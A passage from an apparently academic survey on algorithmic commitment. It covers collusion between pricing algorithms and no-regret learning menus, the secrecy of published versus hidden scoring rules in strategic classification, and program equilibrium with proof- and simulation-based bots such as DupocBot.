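Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices can be high without threats of punishment even when neither seller could earn much more by switching algorithms. Economists usually reserve the word collusion for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing undercutting. On this view, high prices without punishment mean that some seller has failed to maximize profit. In the counterexample, the learner has no swap regret and the optimizer plays its best fixed mix of prices. The optimizer can't average more than its Stackelberg value against such a learner, and the learner can't do better than best-respond to a fixed mix. Each algorithm is therefore approximately a best response to the other among all possible algorithms, so the pair is an approximate equilibrium even if the sellers choose at the same time.

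Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that the outcome is non-competitive but isn't collusion, which requires both parties to be complicit. The learner does what any good pricing algorithm should do when demand is stable, and only the optimizer behaves non-competitively. The example supports this description. Against a rival at $9, the optimizer could charge $8 and earn 8 in the next round rather than an average of 3, and it refrains only because the learner would lower its price in response.

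A regulator can also see that restraint. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* proposes auditing sellers' swap regret, and *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) argues that such an audit would catch the manipulating seller. In the example, the optimizer's regret is 5 per round and the learner's is close to zero. Both sellers have to pass the audit, because one seller without swap regret isn't enough to keep prices low. Hartline adds that a regulator may struggle to tell a manipulator from a seller who prices naively, and would have to restrain both.

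### An algorithm as a menu

The pricing game is one case of the wider problem of choosing an algorithm when the other side will best-respond to it. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, simplifies this problem by ignoring the order of play, since each player's average payoff over a long game depends only on how often each pair of actions occurred. An algorithm's menu is the set of all such long-run frequencies that an opponent can bring about against it, including averages of them. Committing to an algorithm amounts to offering a menu from which the opponent picks its favorite item.

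An opponent can always play one mix forever, so for every mix, a learner's menu must contain an outcome in which the opponent plays that mix and the learner answers with some mix of its own. Any closed, convex set of outcomes that meets this condition is the menu of some algorithm. The learner can also add outcomes to its menu by agreeing with the opponent on a schedule of moves that leads to the new outcome, and returning to its old algorithm if the opponent departs from the schedule.

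One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much in the long run for every possible set of opponent payoffs, and more for some. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it.

If the learner has no weakly dominated actions, all no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu. It consists of every outcome in which the opponent plays some mixed strategy and the learner best-responds, plus averages of these outcomes. The menu of every other no-regret algorithm includes at least these outcomes. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that no-swap-regret algorithms are Pareto-optimal.

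The extra items on other menus can help or hurt the learner. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players always show the same move, each move a third of the time. The learner averages 0 and no single move would have earned more, so it has no regret. But it would have won every round by swapping Rock for Paper, Paper for Scissors and Scissors for Rock. Since a no-regret learner can't average less than 0 in this game, this item is the worst result an opponent could pick for it. Removing the item can't hurt the learner, because whatever the opponent picks instead will give the learner at least as much. So a no-regret algorithm whose menu has finitely many corners is Pareto-optimal if and only if that menu has the same worst outcomes for the learner as the no-swap-regret menu.

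### How a common algorithm fails the test

Follow-the-regularized-leader is a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. Each round, it picks the mix of actions that maximizes past payoff minus a penalty, which discourages sudden jumps to a single action. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that another algorithm dominates it in a game from research on contracts. The learner's payoffs, multiplied by six, are as follows:

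| Learner's action | Opponent plays N | Opponent plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | −1 | 2 |
| **C** | −3 | 3 |

In the first half of the game, the opponent plays Y two thirds of the time. B and C then both average 1, and a slight nudge makes the learner choose C. In the second half, the opponent plays only N. C's total falls sharply, but B's stays above zero until the end, so the learner plays B and loses 1 per round. Over the whole game, the learner averages 0, which it could have guaranteed by always playing A. If it had played A whenever it played B, it would have averaged 1/2. The menu therefore contains a worst outcome that a no-swap-regret menu lacks, so the algorithm fails the test. The result still holds if the payoffs change slightly.

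This doesn't mean everyone should switch to a no-swap-regret algorithm. The algorithm that dominates follow-the-regularized-leader is often not a no-swap-regret algorithm, and there are infinitely many Pareto-optimal menus, including some that belong to algorithms with high regret. In the pricing game, always charging $9 is Pareto-optimal because no algorithm earns more against a rival who wants to charge $10. An ordinary rival would charge $8 and leave the seller with nothing. Pareto-optimality rules out dominated algorithms, but to choose among the rest, a seller needs some idea of which rivals it will face.

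### When the rival's payoffs are uncertain

*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) assumes that the rival is one of several types, and that the learner knows each type's payoffs and probability. The learner commits to an algorithm, the rival sees it, and each type plays the sequence of actions that gives it the highest payoff.

If the learner insists on having no regret, it can find its best algorithm with a single linear program. The program assigns an outcome to each type and maximizes the learner's expected payoff, subject to three conditions:

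- the learner has no regret in any of the outcomes
- no type prefers another type's outcome to its own
- each type gets at least its Stackelberg value, which it could earn against a no-swap-regret learner.

The resulting algorithm offers these outcomes and switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm if the rival deviates from all of them. The time needed grows polynomially with the size of the game and the number of types. The added items can help even when there is only one possible type, because in some games the best no-regret algorithm earns strictly more than any no-swap-regret algorithm.

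Without the no-regret condition, the problem becomes harder. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues can approximate the best algorithm efficiently if either the game or the number of types is small. When both are large, it is NP-hard even to decide whether some algorithm can hold each type to a given payoff. However, a learner who cares only about the worst type can run an efficient algorithm that achieves nearly the best possible guarantee, although the learner may never find out what that guarantee is. The algorithm starts with an overly optimistic menu and revises it downward whenever the rival's play proves it impossible.

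### Whether to hide the algorithm

A seller could instead keep its algorithm private, in which case its payoff depends on what the rival does without seeing it. If the rival also runs a no-swap-regret algorithm, prices fall to $2 or less, and the first seller earns at most 1 rather than 3.60. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove a similar result for two mean-based learners with small enough regret, although their bound on how long this takes exceeds 10⁷⁸ rounds with twenty prices.

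The learner also gains nothing by secretly changing its rule once the optimizer has settled on its mix, because it already charges $9, the best response.

A rule with an explicit threat depends even more on the rival reading it. Over 1,000 rounds, the first seller could announce that it will charge $9 for the first 943 rounds, while the rival must charge $10 and sell nothing. It will then charge $10 so that the rival can sell at $9. If the rival undercuts it during the first 943 rounds, it will charge $1 until the end. The rival earns $513 in total by obeying and at most $507.50 by undercutting in the first round. It will therefore obey if it has read the rule, but will probably undercut at once if it hasn't.

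| First seller's rule | Average profit if the rival knows the rule | Average profit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| No-swap-regret learning | 3.60 | At most 1.00 |
| Threat | 8.49 | About 0.50 |

On these figures, the threat earns more than the learning rule when the rival's chance of knowing it is above about 9%, and neither rule earns more when hidden. But the threat is openly anti-competitive, and a seller may not want a regulator to read it. Hartline notes that current legal theory focuses on explicit agreements, which leaves tacit ways of reaching high prices legal. Publishing an algorithm still carries some risk. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) warns that a firm that publicly adopts a less accurate pricing model could be inviting its rivals to collude.

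The theorems about menus give a seller's payoff only when the rival knows the seller's algorithm and responds to it perfectly over a long game. They don't cover a rival that misreads the algorithm, sees only part of it or has to discover it by trial. The pricing theorem requires less knowledge, since an optimizer that prices at random raises prices without reading its rival's algorithm. But the theorem assumes that each seller observes the other's full price distribution every round, while real sellers see only the prices charged.

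Rivals can respond to a pricing rule without reading its code, as several recent papers illustrate. In Brown and MacKay (2025), *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, one firm commits for several periods to an algorithm that changes prices faster than its rival can. This firm can raise prices on its own, even against a rival too short-sighted to collude. It can earn more than its share of the profits under full collusion, and buyers can end up worse off than under collusion. In simulations where the rival set prices with a learning rule, play quickly converged to the same outcome.

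A firm can commit to how fast its pricing algorithm learns. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models firms that each choose how fast their algorithm moves from a high price to a low one. Prices end up low whatever speeds the firms choose, so they compete only over the profits made on the way. In the paper's example, each firm earns 8 if both charge the high price and −1 if both charge the low price. If their prices differ, the cheaper firm earns 9 and the other −3. Cutting its price therefore gains a firm 1 against a high-priced rival and 2 against a low-priced one, so a firm that lowers its price quickly makes its rival's algorithm follow sooner. If the rival learns at a rate of 1 and both start with a 90% chance of charging the high price, the firm's best rate is about 0.91. When a price cut gains more against a high-priced rival than against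 a low-priced one, each firm always wants to be faster.

Sellers can also reach high prices when neither sees the other's rule. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), people built pricing rules on a dashboard like those that online sellers use. Each rule ran unchanged for 50 periods against another participant's. The dashboard allowed 67,068 distinct rules, and every price from the lowest to the highest could be an equilibrium. Average prices were highest when the dashboard supplied a ready-made tit-for-tat rule, which copies the rival's last move. When language models built the rules, reasoning models often chose tit-for-tat and reached substantially higher prices than people did, while models without reasoning more often undercut and got low prices.

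Outside the laboratory, automation can lower or raise prices. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* finds that online sellers who adopted repricing tools cut their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%. The companies that make these tools have since developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to try to get competitors to raise theirs.

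## Scoring rules that are published or kept secret

Each seller in the previous section faced a single rival, but a lender that scores loan applicants faces thousands of people, any of whom may change what the lender sees to get a better score. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules in this setting. In the standard model, the lender leads by publishing a rule, and applicants best-respond to it. Many real lenders keep their rules secret, hoping that applicants can't game a rule they don't know.

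### Setting a threshold that allows for gaming

An applicant has features x, such as her income and card debt, and a true label h(x), which is 1 if she would repay a loan and −1 if she wouldn't. The lender's rule f assigns 1 (approve) or −1 (reject). Changing her features from x to u has a cost to her of c(x, u) and doesn't affect whether she would repay. She picks the u that maximizes f(u) − c(x, u). Approval is worth 2 more to her than rejection, so she will accept a cost of up to 2 to get it. The lender's error is the share of applicants for whom its decision, after these changes, differs from h(x).

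*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a single feature, which can be thought of as a credit score. True scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, applicants repay if their true score is at least 0, and each extra point costs an applicant 1. If the lender sets its threshold at 0, everyone with a true score between −2 and 0 pays to reach it, and the lender wrongly approves all of them, 47.7% of applicants. If it sets the threshold at 2, everyone with a true score of at least 0 reaches it and nobody else finds it worth the cost, so the lender makes no mistakes.

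This accuracy requires about 95% of qualified applicants to raise their scores. The average cost across all qualified applicants is 1.22, more than half of what approval is worth to them.

### Why a nearly correct guess can be costly

Suppose the lender keeps its threshold secret, so applicants estimate it from decisions about people they know. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the lender's error when applicants respond to their estimate, minus its error when they respond to the true threshold. If this difference is positive, the lender would have a lower error if it published the threshold.

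| True threshold | Applicants' guess | Wrong decisions | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 47.7% | 0.477 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 4.0% | 0.040 |
| 0 | −0.1 | 0% | −0.477 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 47.1% | −0.006 |

If applicants guess that the cutoff is 1.9 when it is 2, they raise their scores only to 1.9, and the lender rejects every qualified applicant whose true score is below 2. This happens even though the guess looks very accurate, since only 0.6% of applicants have true scores between 1.9 and 2. A guess of 2.1 does much less damage because applicants who aim too high still pass, and only those with true scores between 0 and 0.1 wrongly give up.

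Ghalme and colleagues prove that, for any given rule, secrecy can make people fail who would have passed had they known the rule, but never the reverse. Secrecy therefore hurts the lender when most of these people are qualified and helps it when most are not. In the last two rows of the table, the lender has made no allowance for gaming, so the applicants who fail because of secrecy are all unqualified.

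The price of opacity is positive whenever the share of applicants whose result changes under secrecy is more than twice the lender's error under the published rule. Secrecy can correct only decisions that the published rule gets wrong, so the share of corrected decisions can't exceed that error. If the share of changed decisions is more than twice the error, most of the changes must be new mistakes.

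A lender that hides its rule also loses the ability to predict how applicants will respond. If it knew that they would guess 0.1 too high, it could avoid all mistakes by setting the threshold at 1.9, and if it knew that they would guess 0.1 too low, it could do so by setting the threshold at 0. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender who knows how applicants' guesses depend on its rule can again learn a nearly optimal rule from data.

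In simulations of the one-feature example, the price of opacity was about 0.5 when each applicant had seen only a few past decisions. It leveled off at about 0.3 once they had seen roughly 100, even though their estimates were almost exact by then. In a similar test, the price of opacity was about 0.35 in roughly half the runs and 0 in the rest, which fits the different effects of guessing too low and guessing too high.

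They also simulated how applicants would game a rule, using 20,222 real loan requests from the lending platform Prosper. The rule used six features and was designed to withstand gaming. Applicants counted as qualified if Prosper had given their request a good risk grade, whether or not they repaid. Keeping the rule secret raised its error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions and by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. When they had seen few, about half of the qualified applicants who would have passed under a published rule failed. One simulated applicant would have been accepted with her true features, but nearly all of her contacts on the platform had been rejected. She misjudged the rule, changed her features and was rejected too.

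### When the hidden rule keeps changing

Applicants may know last year's rule but not this year's. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models applicants who arrive one at a time and respond to a weighted average of past rules. Each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it, where γ is between 0 and 1, so a higher γ means a longer memory.

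Suppose an applicant can pay down her credit cards or build up savings, but not both. A lender that has long approved people with low card debt secretly switches to approving savers. If γ is 0.9, the old rule still has more than half the weight for the next seven applicants, so they pay down their cards. The lender wrongly rejects every qualified applicant among them. If γ is 0.99, this happens to the next 69. If the lender had announced the switch, it would have made none of these mistakes.

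Shao and colleagues measure how much secrecy hurts a lender by the number of mistakes it can make, in the worst case, while learning the right rule. With published rules, the best possible bound is proportional to k_out × d, where k_out is the largest number of different profiles one applicant can present and d measures how hard the right rule is to learn when nobody games it. With hidden rules, their algorithm's bound is larger by a factor of k_in/(1 − γ), ignoring logarithmic factors.

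The factor 1/(1 − γ) reflects the time applicants take to forget old rules, as in the savings example. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

The other factor, k_in, is the largest number of true profiles that can look the same after applicants change their features. It matters when the current rule rejects every profile an applicant could present. The standard model assumes that she then leaves her features alone, since changing them wouldn't help. If the lender later learns that she was qualified, it knows exactly which true profile it should have approved. But if she changes her features anyway, the lender sees only a profile that up to k_in true profiles could have produced, and it may learn nothing from its mistake.

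This second factor depends on how applicants break ties, and it can arise even when the lender publishes its rule. Secrecy makes it more likely, because a small error in an applicant's estimate can make one hopeless profile look better than another. The memory factor remains even if applicants don't change their features when there is a tie.

These are worst-case results for lenders that don't randomize, in settings where some rule would make no mistakes. Shao and colleagues show that each factor is unavoidable in some cases, but not that a lender must ever face both at once. If there are few candidate rules, a cautious lender can approve any profile that at least one remaining rule would approve. This limits its mistakes to roughly the number of candidate rules, however long applicants' memories are.

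### Who leads when both sides adapt

A lender can also adapt by retraining its model so often that applicants can't keep up. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can turn the lender into the follower.

Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers write emails to get past it, and the filter's owner leads. If the owner retrains it every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers' success depends on how the filter reacts to their new emails. Spammers who learn from experience will choose emails with that reaction in mind, which makes them the leaders. Zrnic and colleagues prove that when one side adapts much faster than the other, natural learning methods lead to the Stackelberg outcome in which the slower side leads.

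The lender and the applicants may both prefer that the lender adapt faster. In a simple version of the paper's regression example, each applicant's true score equals the amount they can repay, and true scores have mean 0 and variance 1. All applicants inflate their scores by the same amount μ, of at most 2. The lender predicts repayment by multiplying the inflated score by a weight θ. Its loss is half the average squared error, or [(1 − θ)² + θ²μ²]/2, and applicants gain θμ.

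| | Inflation (μ) | Weight (θ) | Lender's loss | Applicants' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lender leads** | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Applicants lead** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When the lender sets its rule first, applicants inflate their scores as much as they can for any positive weight, so the lender has to give the scores little weight. When the lender instead responds to the applicants' behavior, its best weight is 1/(1 + μ²), where μ is the amount of inflation. Applicants then gain μ/(1 + μ²), which is highest at μ = 1, and they hold back because the lender would give more inflated scores less weight.

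The lender benefits from its speed only if applicants anticipate its reaction. In this example, adaptation that applicants expect cuts the lender's loss by more than a third. If they didn't know that the lender would adjust the weight, they would inflate their scores by 2 and its best reply would be a weight of 0.2. Its loss would then be 0.40 again, so hidden adaptation would gain it nothing.

The model treats applicants as a single player, which is a strong assumption. One applicant among thousands can't noticeably change the weight by holding back, so she would inflate her score by 2 unless all the applicants coordinated. People sometimes do coordinate against an algorithm. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off together to trigger surge pricing, then returned once fares had risen.

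They also prove that, in a logistic regression model where only unqualified applicants inflate their features, neither side does worse when applicants lead. In simulations of this model, the advantage of having applicants lead disappeared when they could change their features only a little or when 90% of them were qualified. In other games, either side may prefer to lead.

Faster retraining can also make gaming worse. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models populations of lenders and applicants in which more successful strategies spread. When lenders adapt faster, most unqualified applicants can end up faking their information. Applicants imitate what has worked instead of planning for the lenders' reaction, so they have no reason to refrain from faking.

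### When secrecy still helps

A field experiment in Kenya suggests that secrecy can help a decision-maker whose rule doesn't account for gaming. The experiment, reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), involved 1,557 people and a phone app that predicted traits such as income from how people used their phones. Participants could earn money by getting the app to classify them as, for example, high earners. Disclosing a standard rule reduced its performance by 23% on average. The researchers also measured how hard each behavior was to change and found, for instance, that outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. They used these measurements to build a more robust rule, which reduced the loss from disclosure to about 8%.

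If the secret standard rule's performance is set at 100, the published robust rule scores about 92, and the standard rule scores 77 once people have discovered it. By the first section's comparison, secrecy does better if people know the rule less than about 35% (8/23) of the time. Keeping it secret the rest of the time may be difficult. Björkegren and colleagues report that manipulation became common as phone-based lending spread and borrowers learned which behaviors raised their credit limits.

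Secrecy can also help the decision-maker if people's mistaken beliefs happen to suit it. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a lender's applicants have true scores spread evenly between 0 and 2, and only those with at least 1.9 are qualified. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score costs 1 per point. The best published threshold is 2, but everyone with a true score above 1 raises their score to reach it, so the lender judges only 55% of applicants correctly.

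Now suppose applicants think there is a 90% chance that the threshold is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. Most unqualified applicants who raise their scores stop at 1.8, and those already between 1.8 and 1.9 keep the scores they have. Applicants above 1.9 are close enough to 2 that they make the small extra increase to be certain of passing. If the true threshold is 2, the lender makes no mistakes. It can truthfully announce that the threshold is one of these two numbers, which applicants already believed.

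The comparison makes secrecy look better than it is, because only 5% of applicants are qualified. A lender that rejected everyone would be right 95% of the time, but the example doesn't allow thresholds above 2. Applicants would also revise their beliefs once they noticed that nobody passed with 1.8.

A lender may do better still by choosing its rule and how vaguely to announce it together. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies decision-makers who announce several possible rules and privately choose one. An employer might say that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who are good at only one may decide that preparing for both is too much work. People in this model prepare for the worst case, so they change their features only if they can satisfy every announced rule.

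In one simulation, a rule that ignored gaming was right 62.9% of the time, and a published rule that allowed for gaming was right 88.4% of the time. Announcing two possible rules raised accuracy to 94.5%, and announcing three raised it to 99.2%. The true rule had to be linear, meaning it compared a weighted sum of features with a threshold, but several linear rules together can discourage gaming in a pattern that no single linear rule could. Publishing the weights and hiding only the threshold has a much smaller effect, equivalent to making features harder to change.

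For a given true rule, adding more possible rules can make it harder, but never easier, for qualified people to make sure they pass. Adding possible rules can also hurt a decision-maker that designed its rule for publication. When Hikri and Rosenfeld trained such a rule on employment data and then made its weights vague, its accuracy quickly fell to 50%. When they trained the rule and the vagueness together, accuracy rose at first and then leveled off at a moderate amount of vagueness, even when the regulator allowed more.

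## Programs that read each other's source code

Two software agents can read each other's programs before acting, and each program can base its action on what it reads. An agent can then make a binding conditional commitment, such as to cooperate only with a program that will cooperate in return. In lending, by contrast, applicants can respond to a lender's published rule but have no published rules of their own for the lender to read.

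*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) turned this idea into a game. Each player submits a program, which receives the other programs' source code and then outputs an action or a mixed strategy. In a program equilibrium, no player could earn more by submitting a different program.

Conditional promises can contradict each other. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine two shops that each advertise a price $50 below any competitor's. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. The paper avoids this problem by letting each promise depend on the wording of the other promise, not on the resulting action. Two programs could also wait for each other forever, so Tennenholtz requires every program to reach a decision. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also allows programs that never stop, and treats them as having chosen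 a default action such as defection.

### Cooperation in a single round

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, so in the only Nash equilibrium both defect and earn 1. One-sided commitment doesn't help, because a follower who sees the leader's odds still earns more by defecting. The leader can therefore do no better than commit to defection, and its Stackelberg value is 1.

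A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium. No opponent can exploit CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate back.

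The idea is older than the term "program equilibrium". *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to papers from the 1980s. CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares text rather than behavior. If two programmers write the same rule but one adds a comment, their programs defect against each other and earn 1 each.

### A program that looks for proof

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a program that can cooperate with programs unlike itself. It reads the opponent's code and searches for a mathematical proof, at most k characters long, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

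| Opponent | Opponent's action | DupocBot's action | DupocBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
| Always defects | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| CliqueBot | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| Another DupocBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |

These results assume that k is large. With k = 10, DupocBot would defect even against a program that always cooperates, because ten characters are too few to write the proof.

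Two DupocBots cooperate, which is surprising because each seems to need a proof that the other will find a proof that the first will find a proof, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the programs would do, around 95% predicted that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. Suppose a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof. Then, by the theorem, the system can prove the statement itself. For two DupocBots, the statement is "both programs cooperate". One can prove from their code that if this statement has a short enough proof, both will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. By the theorem, then, the proof exists.

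The argument behind the theorem runs roughly as follows:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence, S, that says "if S has a short proof, both programs cooperate".
2. Suppose S does have a short proof. Then the system can verify that proof and combine it with what S says, which gives a slightly longer proof that both programs cooperate.
3. Both programs would find the longer proof and cooperate. So if S has a short proof, both cooperate. That is exactly what S says, so this reasoning proves S.
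4. Since S now has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The proof avoids an infinite regress because S refers to itself directly, so there is no need to trace the programs' nested reasoning about each other. Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which guarantees that DupocBot finds the proof once k is large enough.

No opponent can exploit DupocBot if its proof system proves only true statements. DupocBot cooperates only after proving that the opponent will cooperate, so it never earns 0. An opponent could earn 5 only by defecting while DupocBot cooperates, so no opponent can earn more than 3. Two DupocBots therefore form a program equilibrium.

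The same logic can produce defection. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. It looks more cooperative than DupocBot, but two CupodBots find a proof that they will defect, and they do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. If DupocBot cooperated, it would be cooperating with a defector, which it can't do, so it defects and earns 5 while CupodBot earns 0. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to adopt policies like DupocBot's before revealing their inner workings.

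DupocBot cooperates only when it can verify that the other program will cooperate, so it may defect against a program that would cooperate but has tangled code. The time needed to search through all possible proofs in alphabetical order would also grow exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that a program could try a known proof first. Two DupocBots that started with the right proof would finish in a fraction of a second.

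### Running the other program

A program could also find out what its opponent will do by running it. The simplest program of this kind runs its opponent's code against its own and copies the opponent's move. But if two such programs play each other, each keeps running the other, and neither ever outputs a move.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, prevents programs from simulating each other forever by having them cooperate unconditionally with a small probability. Suppose a program cooperates outright 5% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each run has a 5% chance of being the last, so a decision takes 20 runs on average. The last run cooperates and every run above it copies that, so both players earn 3. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent.

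Unlike DupocBot, this program loses a little to a program that always defects. It cooperates with the defector 5% of the time and earns 0.95 on average, while the defector earns 1.2. The defector's owner could have earned 3 by submitting a copy of this program instead. In this game, two copies are an equilibrium as long as the chance of unconditional cooperation is at most one third. Above that, a player could gain by defecting occasionally.

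Simulation is easy to implement and works on code that is too tangled for proofs. Unlike CliqueBot, it also treats two programs alike if they act alike. But with three players, the simulations can multiply without end. If each program simulates both of the others 95% of the time, every run starts 1.9 new ones on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call this a hydra of simulations. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives programs that are certain to stop even with more than two players. Language models offer another way to read a program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* that the models can often predict from a program's code whether it will cooperate.

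A player who can simulate an opponent but isn't bound to copy it gains nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it will defect whatever it sees. Simulation is useful when the best response depends on the result. In Kovařík and colleagues' lending example from the first section, Alice can pay a fee of 2 to see the move of Bob's robot before she trusts it with her money. In the equilibrium where they do business, Bob's robot cooperates 98% of the time, and Alice simulates it 80% of the time and otherwise trusts it without simulating. She averages 17.6 and Bob 20, whereas both would get 0 without simulation. The robot has to defect occasionally, or Alice would have no reason to pay the fee. If the fee rose above about 16.7, she would do better to decline the deal.

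### How much conditional promises can achieve

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a special case of a general theorem. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can produce any combination of payoffs that independent mixed strategies can produce, provided each player gets at least its minimum. A player's minimum is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it best-responds to them, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

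The proof uses a longer version of CliqueBot that lists a role for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. If all the programs are identical, everyone plays their role. If one differs, the rest punish its owner. Economists call such results folk theorems. They usually concern repeated games, in which players can punish a deviation in later rounds, but programs can respond to it within a single round.

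Kalai and colleagues extend the result to payoffs that require coordination. In one of their games, each of two players either fights for a prize or gives it up.

| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The players would do best to take turns fighting, but they play only once. If each fights independently with the same probability, they do best when that probability is 5/8, and each averages 3.125. If a fair coin decides which one fights, each averages 5.

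The players can flip the coin without having to trust each other. Each submits a sealed number, 1 or 2, with a contract under which the first player fights if the numbers match and the second fights if they don't. A player who picks at random gets an even chance whatever number the other submits. Kalai and colleagues' commitment folk theorem uses a lottery like this. For every finite two-player game, it provides a single set of commitment devices whose equilibria include every payoff pair that a shared lottery could produce and that gives each player at least their minimum. Using a device is voluntary, because each player can still choose an ordinary action without revealing it to the other's device.

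### When programs see only part of the code

Programs often have less information about each other than these theorems assume. One program might be able to query the other without seeing its code, or might have only the name of the company that built it. Duclaux and colleagues studied such cases with eight programs.

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
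| TitForTatBot | If the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | If the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
| DupocBot | If it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates |
| CupodBot | Unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects |

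The payoffs in this study were 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector.

When programs could read each other fully, the equilibria fell into three groups. In one group, players always cooperated and earned 2. In another, they always defected and earned 0. The third was a single equilibrium in which both players cooperated 11/18 of the time and earned 1.5 on average. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submitted DupocBot at least one ninth of the time, which kept defectors from earning more than cooperators. For example, if a player submits CooperateBot two thirds of the time and DupocBot otherwise, DefectBot earns 3 × 2/3 = 2, the same as a cooperator. With any less DupocBot in this mix, DefectBot would earn more than a cooperator.

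Duclaux and colleagues also simulated the replicator dynamic, in which successful programs spread. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. When they added two "troll" programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, the share of populations reaching full cooperation fell to 97.5%.

The outcomes of two match-ups depend on an unsolved problem in logic. DupocBot fails to find a proof when it faces DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. But to prove that DBot will cooperate, DupocBot has to prove that its own search against DefectBot fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within k characters. A similar problem arises with EBot. The main results assume that such a proof doesn't fit. If it does, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation instead of all of them.

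To model partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues replaced the source code that each program reads with a belief, which assigns a probability to each of the eight programs the opponent might be. A program works out what it would do against each one and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution. Suppose DupocBot has a caution of 0.8 and believes that its opponent is DupocBot with probability 0.5, CooperateBot with probability 0.35 and DefectBot with probability 0.15. It would cooperate with the first two, whose probabilities total 0.85, so it cooperates. DupocBot is therefore no longer safe from exploitation, since it loses 1 if the opponent turns out to be DefectBot.

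In the study, transparency is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 to 1. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, so a transparency of 0.48 means about 1.4 bits. In one version, programs were easily confused if they behaved alike, and in the other, if their code looked alike. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

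| Caution | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
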